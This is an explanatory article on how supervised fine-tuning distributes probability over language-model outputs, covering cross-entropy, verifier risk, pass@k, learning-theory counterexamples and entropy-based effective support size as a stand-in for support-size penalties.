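# Entropy and support-size penalties in language-model fine-tuning

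## How fine-tuning assigns probability to outputs

Entropy penalties and support-size penalties are terms added to a language model's training loss to make the model concentrate its probability on fewer outputs. Researchers propose them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with one correct output. After SFT, a model can still give substantial probability to wrong outputs. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) proposes an entropy penalty as a remedy that requires little extra compute. Other researchers instead reward entropy, which encourages the model to spread its probability more widely, often because they worry about diversity collapse, in which the model stops producing acceptable alternatives.

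### From tokens to whole outputs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words. Words in other languages are split into pieces more often. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. The Qwen2.5 models that Dhanakshirur and colleagues fine-tuned have a vocabulary of 151,936 entries.

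Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. A function named the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The result is the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the text "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since the exponential of any number is positive, the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, even if the token makes no sense in context.

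To produce a longer text, the model picks one token, appends it, and computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before position $t$. In the same example the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

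Under this rule, even a small probability of unsuitable tokens compounds over a long output. If a model gives 1% of its probability to such tokens at every position, the chance of drawing none of them in 200 tokens is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

How often such tokens turn up also depends on decoding, the procedure that picks a token from each distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same text every time, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as generic and often repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. This adds variety but can also pick tokens from the tail, the many tokens with very small probability each. Any single tail token is rarely drawn, but together they hold enough probability to produce odd sentences fairly often.

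The usual adjustment is temperature, a number $\tau$ that divides every logit before the softmax. At $\tau = 0.5$ the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at $\tau = 0.1$ it reaches 0.95, and at $\tau = 100$ each of the four words has probability 0.25. Temperature does not change the model's weights. It also preserves the ranking of the tokens, so it does not affect greedy decoding.

### Cross-entropy and its gradient

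SFT changes the weights. Its standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the demonstrated tokens, averaged over the length of the demonstration:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If "all the" were the demonstration, the two terms would be −log 0.44 ≈ 0.82 and −log 0.77 ≈ 0.26, which average to a loss of 0.54. At each position the model receives the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have predicted different ones. The loss therefore depends only on the probability the model assigns to the demonstrator's token at each position.

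Training uses gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with each parameter and then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the gradient for the logits at one position as the model's distribution minus the target distribution, which puts 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on every other token. A descent step therefore raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

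*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four tokens. The model assigns them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the third token, labelled C below. The logits change in the ratio −0.4, −0.3, +0.8, −0.1, so C's logit rises by as much as the other three fall combined. The last column shows the probabilities after a step of size 0.1, recomputed with the softmax.

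| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4000 | −0.04 | 0.3878 |
| B | 0.3000 | −0.03 | 0.2937 |
| C (demonstrated) | 0.2000 | +0.08 | 0.2186 |
| D | 0.1000 | −0.01 | 0.0999 |

The logits fall in proportion to probability, but the probabilities themselves do not. D's logit went down and D kept almost exactly the share it had, because the drop in A's score also shrank the total that the softmax divides by. The softmax derivatives set out in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) lead to a general rule. Write $p_c$ for the probability of the demonstrated token and $S$ for the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the probability of any other token $j$ by roughly

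$$\eta\, p_j\,(S - p_c - p_j)$$

This is positive whenever $p_j$ is smaller than $S - p_c$, so a step on a correct demonstration can raise the probability of tokens that nobody demonstrated. If A, B, C and D start at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and C is again the demonstrated token, the same step raises B from 0.250 to 0.252 and D from 0.050 to 0.051, while A loses the probability that the other three gain. The effect ends by the time C is the most probable token, because $S$ can never exceed the largest probability in the distribution. From then on, each further small step lowers the probability of every other token.

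Training on a demonstrated token lowers the logits of all other tokens, including any that would also be appropriate. In Li and colleagues' example, "I like coffee", training lowers the logit of "tea" by the same formula that applies to nonsense. The gradient reaches zero only when the demonstrated token has a probability of 1. In a real network, a gradient step changes weights that every context shares, so one demonstration also shifts probabilities in contexts it doesn't contain. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats logits as independent variables.

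### Entropy

Cross-entropy depends on a single token's probability. Shannon entropy depends on the whole distribution, and measures how widely it is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A distribution with all its probability on one token has an entropy of zero. One that gives 0.95 to one token and 0.05 to another has an entropy of −0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05, or about 0.20 with natural logarithms. Four tokens at 0.25 each have an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. The "So long and thanks for" distribution has an entropy of 1.21, so it is much closer to even than to certain.

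Entropy does not depend on which token is correct. Swapping the 0.95 and the 0.05 leaves the entropy at 0.20, even if the swap moves most of the probability from a correct token to a wrong one. An entropy penalty adds this quantity to the loss, so the loss needs another term to determine which tokens should receive more probability. In SFT, that term is cross-entropy.

### Verifiers and pass rates

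For some tasks, a program called a verifier can decide whether an output is acceptable. The correct set for a prompt contains every output that the verifier accepts. In Dhanakshirur and colleagues' work, the verifier for arithmetic word problems checks only the final number against an answer key. For harder mathematics, it also accepts a different expression with the same value. For code, it runs the program against a set of tests and rejects anything that raises an error or takes more than two seconds. The correct set therefore includes derivations that reach the right number despite a faulty step, and programs with bugs that the tests don't detect.

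A problem usually has many correct outputs. One of the training problems in Jurafsky and Martin concerns two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8. The demonstration multiplies 2 by 16 to get 32 and 2 by 8 to get 16, then adds the results to get 48. Adding 16 and 8 first and then doubling is also correct, and either method can be worded in many ways. Programs vary even more, since renaming one variable produces a different output that behaves identically. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave this as one reason for running programs against tests instead of comparing them with a reference solution. A training set typically has only one worked solution per problem, because one is enough to show how to solve the problem and nobody could write out all of them.

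The usual score on such tasks is pass@k, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of k sampled outputs. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 (pass@100). Even a small probability on a correct program can noticeably raise pass@k when k is large. On one of the problems, a single sample passed with probability 0.005, which gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent samples.

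Running exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c samples that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no success. With 10 samples, 2 successes and k = 5, there are 252 groups and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 0.78. The tempting shortcut of putting the observed pass rate into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 0.67, and the paper shows that this shortcut is biased.

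The best sampling temperature for pass@k depends on k, the number of samples drawn. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred near-copies of one program are little more likely to include a correct one than a single copy is. Spreading probability over more outputs therefore helps users who can test many answers, but not those who want only one.

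Papers also use the name pass@1 for two different measurements. Sampled pass@1 estimates how much probability the model puts on the correct set, while greedy pass@1 records whether the greedy output passes. If the right token in a one-token answer has probability 0.4 and two wrong tokens have 0.3 each, greedy decoding scores 100% on that problem and sampling scores 40% on average. Dhanakshirur and colleagues point out that two models can produce identical greedy text even if they differ enormously in the probability they give to wrong outputs.

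### Reinforcement learning after SFT

SFT is rarely the last stage of training. Jurafsky and Martin describe a sequence of pretraining, SFT, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the final stage, the model samples outputs, a verifier scores them, and the update raises the probability of those that scored well. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as the preferred method for eliciting reasoning, and notes that developers have extended it to tasks where outputs are scored with a rubric instead of a strict check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training two SFT versions of the model, one for plain instructions and one for extended reasoning, and then running reinforcement learning separately on each.

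Verifier-based reinforcement learning starts from the distribution that SFT produces, and the verifier can reward only what the model samples. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 synthetic tasks about diagnosing failed training runs. In a pilot, SFT on 1,200 demonstrations brought a model to a score of 0.785 on the hard portion. In the main experiment, they followed SFT with 60 steps of GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards. Scores rose by 0.22 points on familiar kinds of task, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. The model's remaining errors were mostly the same in every sample, which probably left GRPO few differences to learn from. This was a short run on one artificial benchmark that SFT had nearly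 solved, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

Suppose that, after SFT, the model gives the demonstrated solution to the pizza problem a probability of 0.3. The other 0.7 could go to the version that adds first and doubles afterwards, or to solutions that arrive at 40 slices, and the cross-entropy on that demonstration would be the same. This leaves open where the remaining probability goes and whether a penalty can direct it.

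## Unsupported outputs and what cross-entropy leaves open

Suppose two models both give the demonstrated solution to the pizza problem a probability of 0.3, and divide the rest differently between two other responses:

| Response | Does the demonstrator give it? | Does the verifier accept it? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies first, then adds: 48 | Always | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
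| Adds first, then doubles: 48 | Never | Yes | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Counts only one small pizza: 40 | Never | No | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Both models have the same cross-entropy on the demonstration, but a sampled response is wrong 10% of the time with model A and 60% of the time with model B.

### Support, correct set and verifier risk

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. Dhanakshirur and colleagues define the verifier risk of a model $h$ as the probability that a sampled output lies outside the correct set $C_x$, averaged over prompts $x$:

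$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y \notin C_x} h(y \mid x)\Big]$$

On the pizza problem, this is 0.1 for model A and 0.6 for model B. Sampled pass@1 estimates one minus the verifier risk.

The demonstrator, the person or process that writes the training outputs, also has a distribution over outputs, with its own support. An output is unsupported if the demonstrator gives it probability zero. In the table, adding first is correct but unsupported, because this demonstrator always multiplies first. Dhanakshirur and colleagues assume that the demonstrator never errs, so every output the verifier rejects is unsupported, though an unsupported output can still be correct. Both models give 0.7 of their probability to unsupported outputs, so their verifier risk is at most 0.7. The actual risk is fairly close to this bound for model B and far below it for model A.

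Neither property depends on how probable an output is under the model. If a model gives each of the 200 tokens in a correct solution a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. Almost any long output is this improbable, so a model can have low verifier risk even if each correct output is very unlikely on its own. A model's most probable response can also be wrong, as model B's is.

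The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a language model's own support contains every possible token sequence. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the probability of unsupported outputs but cannot make it zero.

### A counterexample with three answers

Dhanakshirur and colleagues construct a case in which minimising cross-entropy picks a policy that is often wrong over one that is never wrong. A policy gives each prompt a distribution over answers. Of the three possible answers, 1 and 2 are correct and 3 is wrong. The demonstrator's policy $u$ gives the answers probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) on every prompt.

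The learner has to choose between $u$ and a large family of alternatives. On every prompt, each alternative gives probability 5/8 to one of the two correct answers (answer 1 or answer 2), 1/8 to the other, and 1/4 to the wrong answer. The family contains an alternative for every possible way of choosing which correct answer gets 5/8 on each prompt.

Suppose the training set has four different prompts, with the demonstrations 1, 2, 2, 1. One of the rivals has favourites that match these demonstrations, so it gives each demonstration a probability of 5/8, while $u$ gives each 1/2. The rival's average loss is −log(5/8) ≈ 0.470, compared with −log(1/2) ≈ 0.693 for $u$. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore selects the rival over $u$, even though the rival answers wrongly a quarter of the time on every prompt.

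Adding demonstrations with new prompts makes this worse, because some rival still agrees with all of them. After $m$ demonstrations, the data are $(5/4)^m$ times as probable under the best-fitting rival as under $u$, which is a factor of about 9 for 10 demonstrations and about 5 billion for 100. No demonstration contains answer 3, so its probability never enters the loss.

The argument depends on prompts not repeating. A prompt that appears once favours the best-fitting rival by 0.223, the difference between the two losses. A prompt that appears twice with the same answer favours the rival by 0.446. If the two answers differ, the rival gives one of them a probability of only 1/8, and the prompt favours $u$ by 1.163. These two cases are equally likely, so a prompt that appears twice favours $u$ by 0.358 on average. With a large fixed pool of prompts, the data start to favour $u$ at about 0.8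 demonstrations per prompt in the pool.

The proof avoids this by choosing a new pool for each sample size, with $m(m-1)/2$ prompts for $m$ demonstrations. For 100 demonstrations the pool has 4,950 prompts, and the chance that no prompt repeats among the demonstrations is about 37%. This rules out PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires a single sample size that works for every distribution of prompts. More data may still help on a particular distribution.

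A developer who checked the loss on held-out demonstrations would reject a rival, because on new prompts its favourite matches the demonstration only half the time. Its average loss there is 1.275, compared with 0.693 for $u$. The example also depends on a restricted set of policies. If the family included policies that give their favourite a probability of 1, minimising cross-entropy would select one of them, and its training loss and verifier risk would both be zero. Within the original family, a sufficiently strong penalty on support size would select $u$.

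### When maximum likelihood learns

Minimising cross-entropy over a set of policies is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the policy under which the data are most probable. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, asked what a learner must know in advance for this method to work. Suppose the demonstrator never errs and belongs to a known finite class $\Pi$ of policies. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, maximum likelihood on $m$ demonstrations has a verifier risk of at most

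$$\frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

With a million candidate policies, about 2,100 demonstrations bring the risk below 5% with 95% confidence. The three-answer example has far more candidate policies, 2^4950 on a pool of 4,950 prompts, so the bound on the risk stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until there are more than 20,000 demonstrations.

Assuming a small class of demonstrators is restrictive because it requires knowing how a particular author chooses among correct solutions, including their wording. Joshi and colleagues instead assume a small class of candidate answer keys, each specifying the correct outputs for every prompt. The demonstrator can then choose among correct outputs in any way. Maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption, and how it fails depends on which policies it searches.

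The first result considers maximum likelihood over all policies that keep to one of the candidate answer keys. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and the true key accepts only 0, while a more lenient candidate key accepts both. Every demonstration shows 0, which fits both keys. A policy can then return 0 on every training prompt and 1 on every new prompt and still have the highest possible likelihood. If almost all test prompts are new, its accuracy is close to zero. This failure occurs because the training loss cannot distinguish this policy from one that always answers 0, which has the same likelihood and is always right.

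The second result has no ties. Maximum likelihood searches over one policy per key, which chooses uniformly among the outputs that key accepts. Twenty possible answers are enough to make it fail. Suppose the true key accepts 11 of them, a false key accepts 10, and the demonstrator always gives the one answer they share. The true key's policy gives that answer a probability of 1/11, and the false key's policy gives it 1/10. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false key, however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting policy is right only 10% of the time. With more possible answers, its accuracy can be made arbitrarily low. A penalty on support size would not correct this choice, because the false key's policy also has the smaller support.

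### Learning from candidate answer keys

Joshi and colleagues propose a different learner, which keeps a weight on every candidate key, starting at 1. For each prompt it returns the answer with the greatest total weight among the keys that accept it. It then sees one correct demonstration, but never finds out whether its own answer was right. The update depends on both:

- If a key rejects the demonstration, its weight drops to zero.
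- If a key accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer, its weight doubles.
- If a key accepts both, its weight stays the same.

The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstration did, so doubling never adds more weight than the first rule removes. The total therefore never exceeds its starting value, the number of keys $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true key accepts every demonstration, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes it weighs $2^M$, so $M$ is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$. With a million keys, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. The corresponding guarantee for a plain majority vote among the keys that still fit the data is at most 999,999 mistakes.

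In each of the failures above, at least one answer is acceptable under every candidate key, so this learner answers correctly from the first prompt without needing to identify the true key, which demonstrations alone may never reveal.

Its drawback is the computation it requires. A direct implementation stores and updates a weight for every key, so time and memory grow in proportion to the number of keys. If the keys are neural networks, the number of keys is exponential in the number of parameters. Ten 32-bit parameters allow 2^320 settings, or about 10^96. The learner also has to find the highest-weighted answer among all possible outputs, and Joshi and colleagues assume that it can. They hope for heuristic versions, but leave open which class of keys to use for language models and how to build a key from a pretrained model, which supplies only a policy.

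The guarantee also weakens if demonstrators make mistakes. This learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to match a flawless demonstrator to within an error of $\varepsilon$, but proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an arbitrary demonstrator. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that no learner that returns a single answer can do better in general. In its example there are two answers, and the demonstrator gives the right one only slightly more than half the time. To do as well as the demonstrator, the learner has to detect that small bias. If it may return both answers and needs only one to be right, it doesn't have to detect the bias, and a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is again enough.

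### From constructed classes to pretrained networks

In these constructions, as in real fine-tuning, prompts rarely repeat. Other features are less realistic. In the constructed classes, a policy's behaviour on one prompt places little or no constraint on its behaviour on the next, whereas a network's shared weights link the two. The rivals in the three-answer example must give a quarter of their probability to a wrong answer even on prompts they fit well, but a network can keep raising the probability of the demonstrated solution until little remains for anything else. The first failure in Joshi and colleagues' paper involves a tie, and gradient descent does not break ties arbitrarily. It starts from a pretrained model that already favours some outputs, which affects the result.

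The theorems show that a low training loss does not guarantee a low verifier risk. How much probability a fine-tuned network gives to wrong answers has to be measured by experiment. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, with one solution per question that reached the right answer. Average pass@1 on six much harder mathematics benchmarks fell from 11.08% to 9.25%, so verifier risk rose even though all the training answers were correct. This result is only loosely related to the counterexample, because the drop may come from the change in difficulty or from the style of the solutions, which followed prescribed methods.

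### Several demonstrations per prompt

In the three-answer example, a second demonstration for every prompt would be enough on average to make cross-entropy prefer $u$, because the demonstrator often gives a different answer the second time. RRV and colleagues tested this idea in practice by training separate models on different numbers of solutions per question. To generate the solutions, they prompted the model with problem-solving methods from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards, and kept those with the right final answer.

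| Solutions per question | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.08% | 46.30% |
| 1 | 9.25% | 46.92% |
| 4 | 10.40% | 47.04% |
| 16 | 11.29% | 47.67% |
| 64 | 11.50% | 48.17% |

Training on more solutions recovered the lost pass@1, but with 64 solutions it was only 0.42 points above the original model's. The 64-solution training set was also 64 times as large as the smallest one, so the amount of data may explain part of the improvement. Training on the model's own correct solutions without Pólya's methods (STaR) gave a higher pass@1 of 13.02%, but its pass@64 of 46.32% was no better than the original model's.

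To separate variety from quantity, RRV and colleagues compared two training sets of 7,408 examples each. One had a single solution for each of 7,408 questions, and the other had 16 solutions for each of 463 questions. Training on the second set gave results that were about 7% better in relative terms, and better at every number of samples. They measured this after further reinforcement learning, so it shows which set better prepared the model for that stage and does not isolate the effect on SFT.

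*Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison directly after SFT, with 300 examples in every training set. On the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, training on 300 problems with one solution each gave a pass@1 of 49.3% and a pass@16 of 77.4%. Training on 100 problems with three randomly chosen solutions each gave 49.1% and 77.2%, so extra solutions alone did not raise the scores. Selecting problems and solutions for variety of method raised them to 52.6% and 79.3%. Part of this gain came from the choice of problems, since varied solutions to randomly chosen problems gave a pass@16 of 77.4%, the same as single solutions.

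Random solutions may add little because they are often near-copies of each other. Ju and colleagues had a language model compare solutions to 1,600 problems, each with at least ten solutions. For 58% of the problems, all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a way to get more variety by showing the model its earlier solutions to a problem before it writes the next. The method trains on every solution without checking whether it is correct. But when RRV and colleagues trained models on varied solutions with wrong final answers and then applied reinforcement learning, the models did worse on all six benchmarks than models that had skipped the training on these solutions.

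The number of solutions needed also varies between problems. *CoScale-RL* (2026) reports fine-tuning on 90 combinatorics and probability problems, with one to ten correct solutions for each. It counts a problem as solvable if at least one of 16 sampled responses is correct, and some problems became solvable only with more solutions.

Even unlimited demonstrations can leave the set of correct answers unknown if the demonstrator always answers a given prompt the same way. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers in which demonstrations are not enough for any learner, whatever its loss function. In one case, answer 1 is correct on every prompt, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the prompt. In the other, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. If the demonstrator never gives answer 1 and always gives the same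 answer to the same prompt, the data can be identical in both cases. The learner then cannot tell whether answer 1 is right or wrong on a new prompt. Seeing one full set of correct answers, or asking a verifier about answer 1 once, would distinguish the two cases.

Even when demonstrations suffice, the learner may need many more of them than it would need full sets of correct answers. If each prompt has up to $\ell$ correct answers, the hardest classes that Hanneke and colleagues construct require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$ demonstrations, but only about $1/\varepsilon$ full sets. These classes of answer keys are infinite, so Joshi and colleagues' $1/\varepsilon$ rate, which applies to finite classes, does not cover them.

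Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, consider the case where no candidate key is exactly right. They measure how many more mistakes a learner makes than the best candidate key, counting a key as wrong in any round where its set of answers differs from the true one. If the learner sees only one correct answer per round, this excess can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with three candidates. If the learner also finds out whether its own answer was wrong, the excess grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

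## Support size and its measurable substitutes

In the three-answer example, a penalty on support size selects the right policy without extra demonstrations, because $u$ gives probability to two answers and every other candidate policy gives it to three. The same penalty would have no effect on a language model. The softmax never returns zero, so the support at each position of a Qwen2.5 output is all 151,936 tokens before and after training. The penalty is therefore a constant, and adding it to the loss doesn't change which weights minimise the loss.

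Even a model that could produce exact zeros would be hard to train this way, because support size is a step function. The distribution (0.999, 0.001) has a support size of two, which drops to one only when the smaller probability reaches exactly zero. The gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists, so it gives gradient descent no direction. Dhanakshirur and colleagues add that the count is extremely sensitive to numerical precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token's probability rounds to zero if its logit is more than about 104 below the highest one, so the count would partly depend on the number format.

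The verifier judges whole outputs, and there are too many to count. A vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^N$ sequences of length $N$ (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025, *LLM Probability Concentration*). For Qwen2.5 and 200 tokens, that is about $10^{1036}$.

### Effective support size

The usual substitute is an effective support size, which varies smoothly and gives less weight to rare outcomes. Grendár (2006), in *Entropy and Effective Support Size*, motivates it by comparing (0.5, 0.5) with (0.999, 0.001). Both have a support of two, but the second distribution almost always produces the same outcome, so a useful measure should be 2 for the first and close to 1 for the second. Grendár asks for four properties:

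- The measure changes continuously with the probabilities, and relabelling the outcomes leaves it the same.
- It is 1 if a single outcome has all the probability, $m$ if $m$ outcomes are equally likely, and never outside that range for $m$ outcomes.
- Adding an impossible outcome does not change it.
- For two independent variables, the measure of the pair is the product of the separate measures. A fair coin (2) and a fair three-way choice (3) together give 6.

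A whole family of measures has these properties:

$$S_\alpha(p) = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

The order $\alpha$ can be any positive number except 1, where a limit takes the formula's place. The logarithm of $S_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$. Dhanakshirur and colleagues adopt both the properties and the family. Four values of $\alpha$ have simple interpretations:

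- As $\alpha$ tends to 0, $p^\alpha$ tends to 1 for every positive probability and stays at 0 for a probability of zero. The exponent outside the bracket tends to 1, so $S_\alpha$ tends to the support size.
- As $\alpha$ tends to 1, the numerator and denominator of $\log S_\alpha = \log(\sum p_i^\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ both tend to 0. The ratio of their derivatives gives the limit, $-\sum p_i \log p_i$. This is the Shannon entropy $H$, so $S_1 = e^{H}$.
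- At $\alpha = 2$, $S_2 = 1/\sum p_i^2$. The sum is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws give the same outcome. For a fair die it is 1/6, so $S_2$ is 6.
- As $\alpha$ tends to infinity, $S_\alpha$ tends to 1 divided by the largest probability, and the other probabilities stop mattering.

For any distribution, $S_\alpha$ falls or stays the same as $\alpha$ rises. The table gives $S_\alpha$ at several orders for three distributions. In the last one, a single token has probability 0.99 and the other 151,935 tokens in the Qwen2.5 vocabulary share the remaining 0.01 equally.

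| Order α | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.99 and an even tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to 0 (support size) | 2 | 3 | 151,936 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.39 | about 33,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.95 | about 1,600 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 2 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 2 (collision) | 2 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Tends to infinity | 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

### Where the substitutes disagree with the count

If the first two answers are correct and the third is wrong, (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a verifier risk of zero and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has a risk of 5%. Both support size and $S_{0.25}$ are smaller for the first distribution. Above an order of about 0.46, including at the Shannon order, the ranking reverses, and a penalty on effective support favours the distribution that is sometimes wrong. The four properties allow this reversal because none of them requires a substitute to rank distributions in the same order as support size.

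Shannon entropy can still give the right ranking. The rivals in the three-answer example have probabilities of 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4, which give an $S_1$ of 2.46 and an $S_2$ of 2.13. Both values are above the 2 for $u$ because the rivals spread their probability widely enough, whereas (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) puts most of its probability on one answer.

An entropy penalty can also be larger for a less harmful distribution. The even tail has an entropy of 0.18, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens, so the penalty on the two-token choice would be about four times as large. That choice does no harm if the two tokens begin equally good wordings, but the tail could do a lot of harm, because a 1% chance of an unsuitable token at every position affects most long outputs. An uneven tail with the same total probability has lower entropy, so the penalty on it would be smaller still.

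Orders near 0 put much more weight on the tail. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured the share of $\sum p_i^\alpha$ that came from tokens outside the 100 most likely ones. At the weakest penalty they tried, that share was 5% for $\alpha = 0.25$ and 48% for $\alpha = 0.1$. With the even tail above, the share would be more than 99% at either order, so the tails in their models were much lighter. Training with such small orders gave lower accuracy than training with Shannon entropy.

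Getting close to the actual count requires an extremely small order. If every nonzero probability is at least $\eta$, Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove that

$$0 \le |\text{supp}(p)| - S_\alpha(p) \le \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(1 - \eta^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\Big)$$

If the smallest probability is one in ten billion, this guarantees an error below one token only if $\alpha$ is below about $4 \times 10^{-12}$. For a softmax, a perfect approximation would still be the constant 151,936.

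Grendár prefers the Shannon order for other reasons, one being that very high orders discard too much information. If one distribution is (0.95, 0.05) and another has the same 0.95 but splits the 0.05 among 99 outcomes, the infinite order gives 1.053 for both, while the Shannon order gives 1.220 and 1.535. Grendár also extends the fourth property to variables that depend on each other, as successive words do, by requiring the product of their separate measures to exceed the measure of the pair. Only the Shannon order always meets this stronger requirement. In one of Grendár's examples, the infinite order gives 2 and 1.43 for the separate variables, and their product of 2.86 is less than the 3.33 it gives for the pair. These are good reasons to describe a distribution by its Shannon entropy, but they have no bearing on whether lowering that entropy removes wrong answers.

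### Effective support in language models

Yang and colleagues apply $e^H$ to the distribution over whole outputs and take the $N$th root, where $N$ is the output length. They call the result the branching factor, which can be read as the effective number of choices per token. They estimated it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, comparing base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with versions trained to follow instructions and human preferences. That training typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth. At the start of an output, it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. A branching factor of 1.2 sustained over 200 tokens would still correspond to about 7 quadrillion effective outputs.

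Averages like this hide how much the effective number of choices varies between positions. *HE-SNR* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy over the ten most likely tokens at each position in 500 successful attempts to fix real software issues. Where the recorded token was not the model's first choice, the entropies clustered near ln 2 and ln 3, the values for an even choice between two tokens and among three. Where the recorded token was not among the top two, the entropies of weaker checkpoints centred on ln 4 and those of stronger ones peaked at ln 3.

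An entropy of about ln 2 can come from two equally likely tokens, or from one token with probability 0.894 and 29 others that share the remainder evenly. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, distinguish the two cases with the ratio $R = S_2/S_1$, which is 1 only if all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely, and is 0.62 in the second case. They computed $S_1$ and $S_2$ over the 30 most likely tokens for three Qwen and Llama models, on general instructions, code and mathematics. Where $R$ was high, $S_1$ clustered near 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10.

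Their examples show what kinds of choice lie behind the whole numbers:

- After "multiply both sides", a model gave 0.5 each to "of" and "by".
- After "Now," in a calculation, it gave a third each to "divide", "let" and "we".
- For the last digit of a journal article's first page, it gave 0.198 to each of the five odd digits, perhaps because articles often start on right-hand pages.
- The cluster at 10 came largely from identifiers, dates and web addresses, where any digit could come next.

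Instruction tuning generally made near-even choices among one to five tokens more common. Above five tokens, the trend weakened or reversed. The *LP-SFT* paper uses these results to motivate a training objective that preserves the relative probabilities of the alternatives.

Part of the clustering occurs because entropy barely changes near an even split. If a model divided its probability between two tokens and every split were equally common, 32% of the distributions would have an $S_1$ between 1.9 and 2.0, and only 7% between 1.4 and 1.5. A peak near 2 therefore doesn't show that models tend towards even splits. The measurements do show that a handful of tokens often share nearly all of the top 30's probability. They leave out everything below the top 30, so they can't show how much probability is in the tail.

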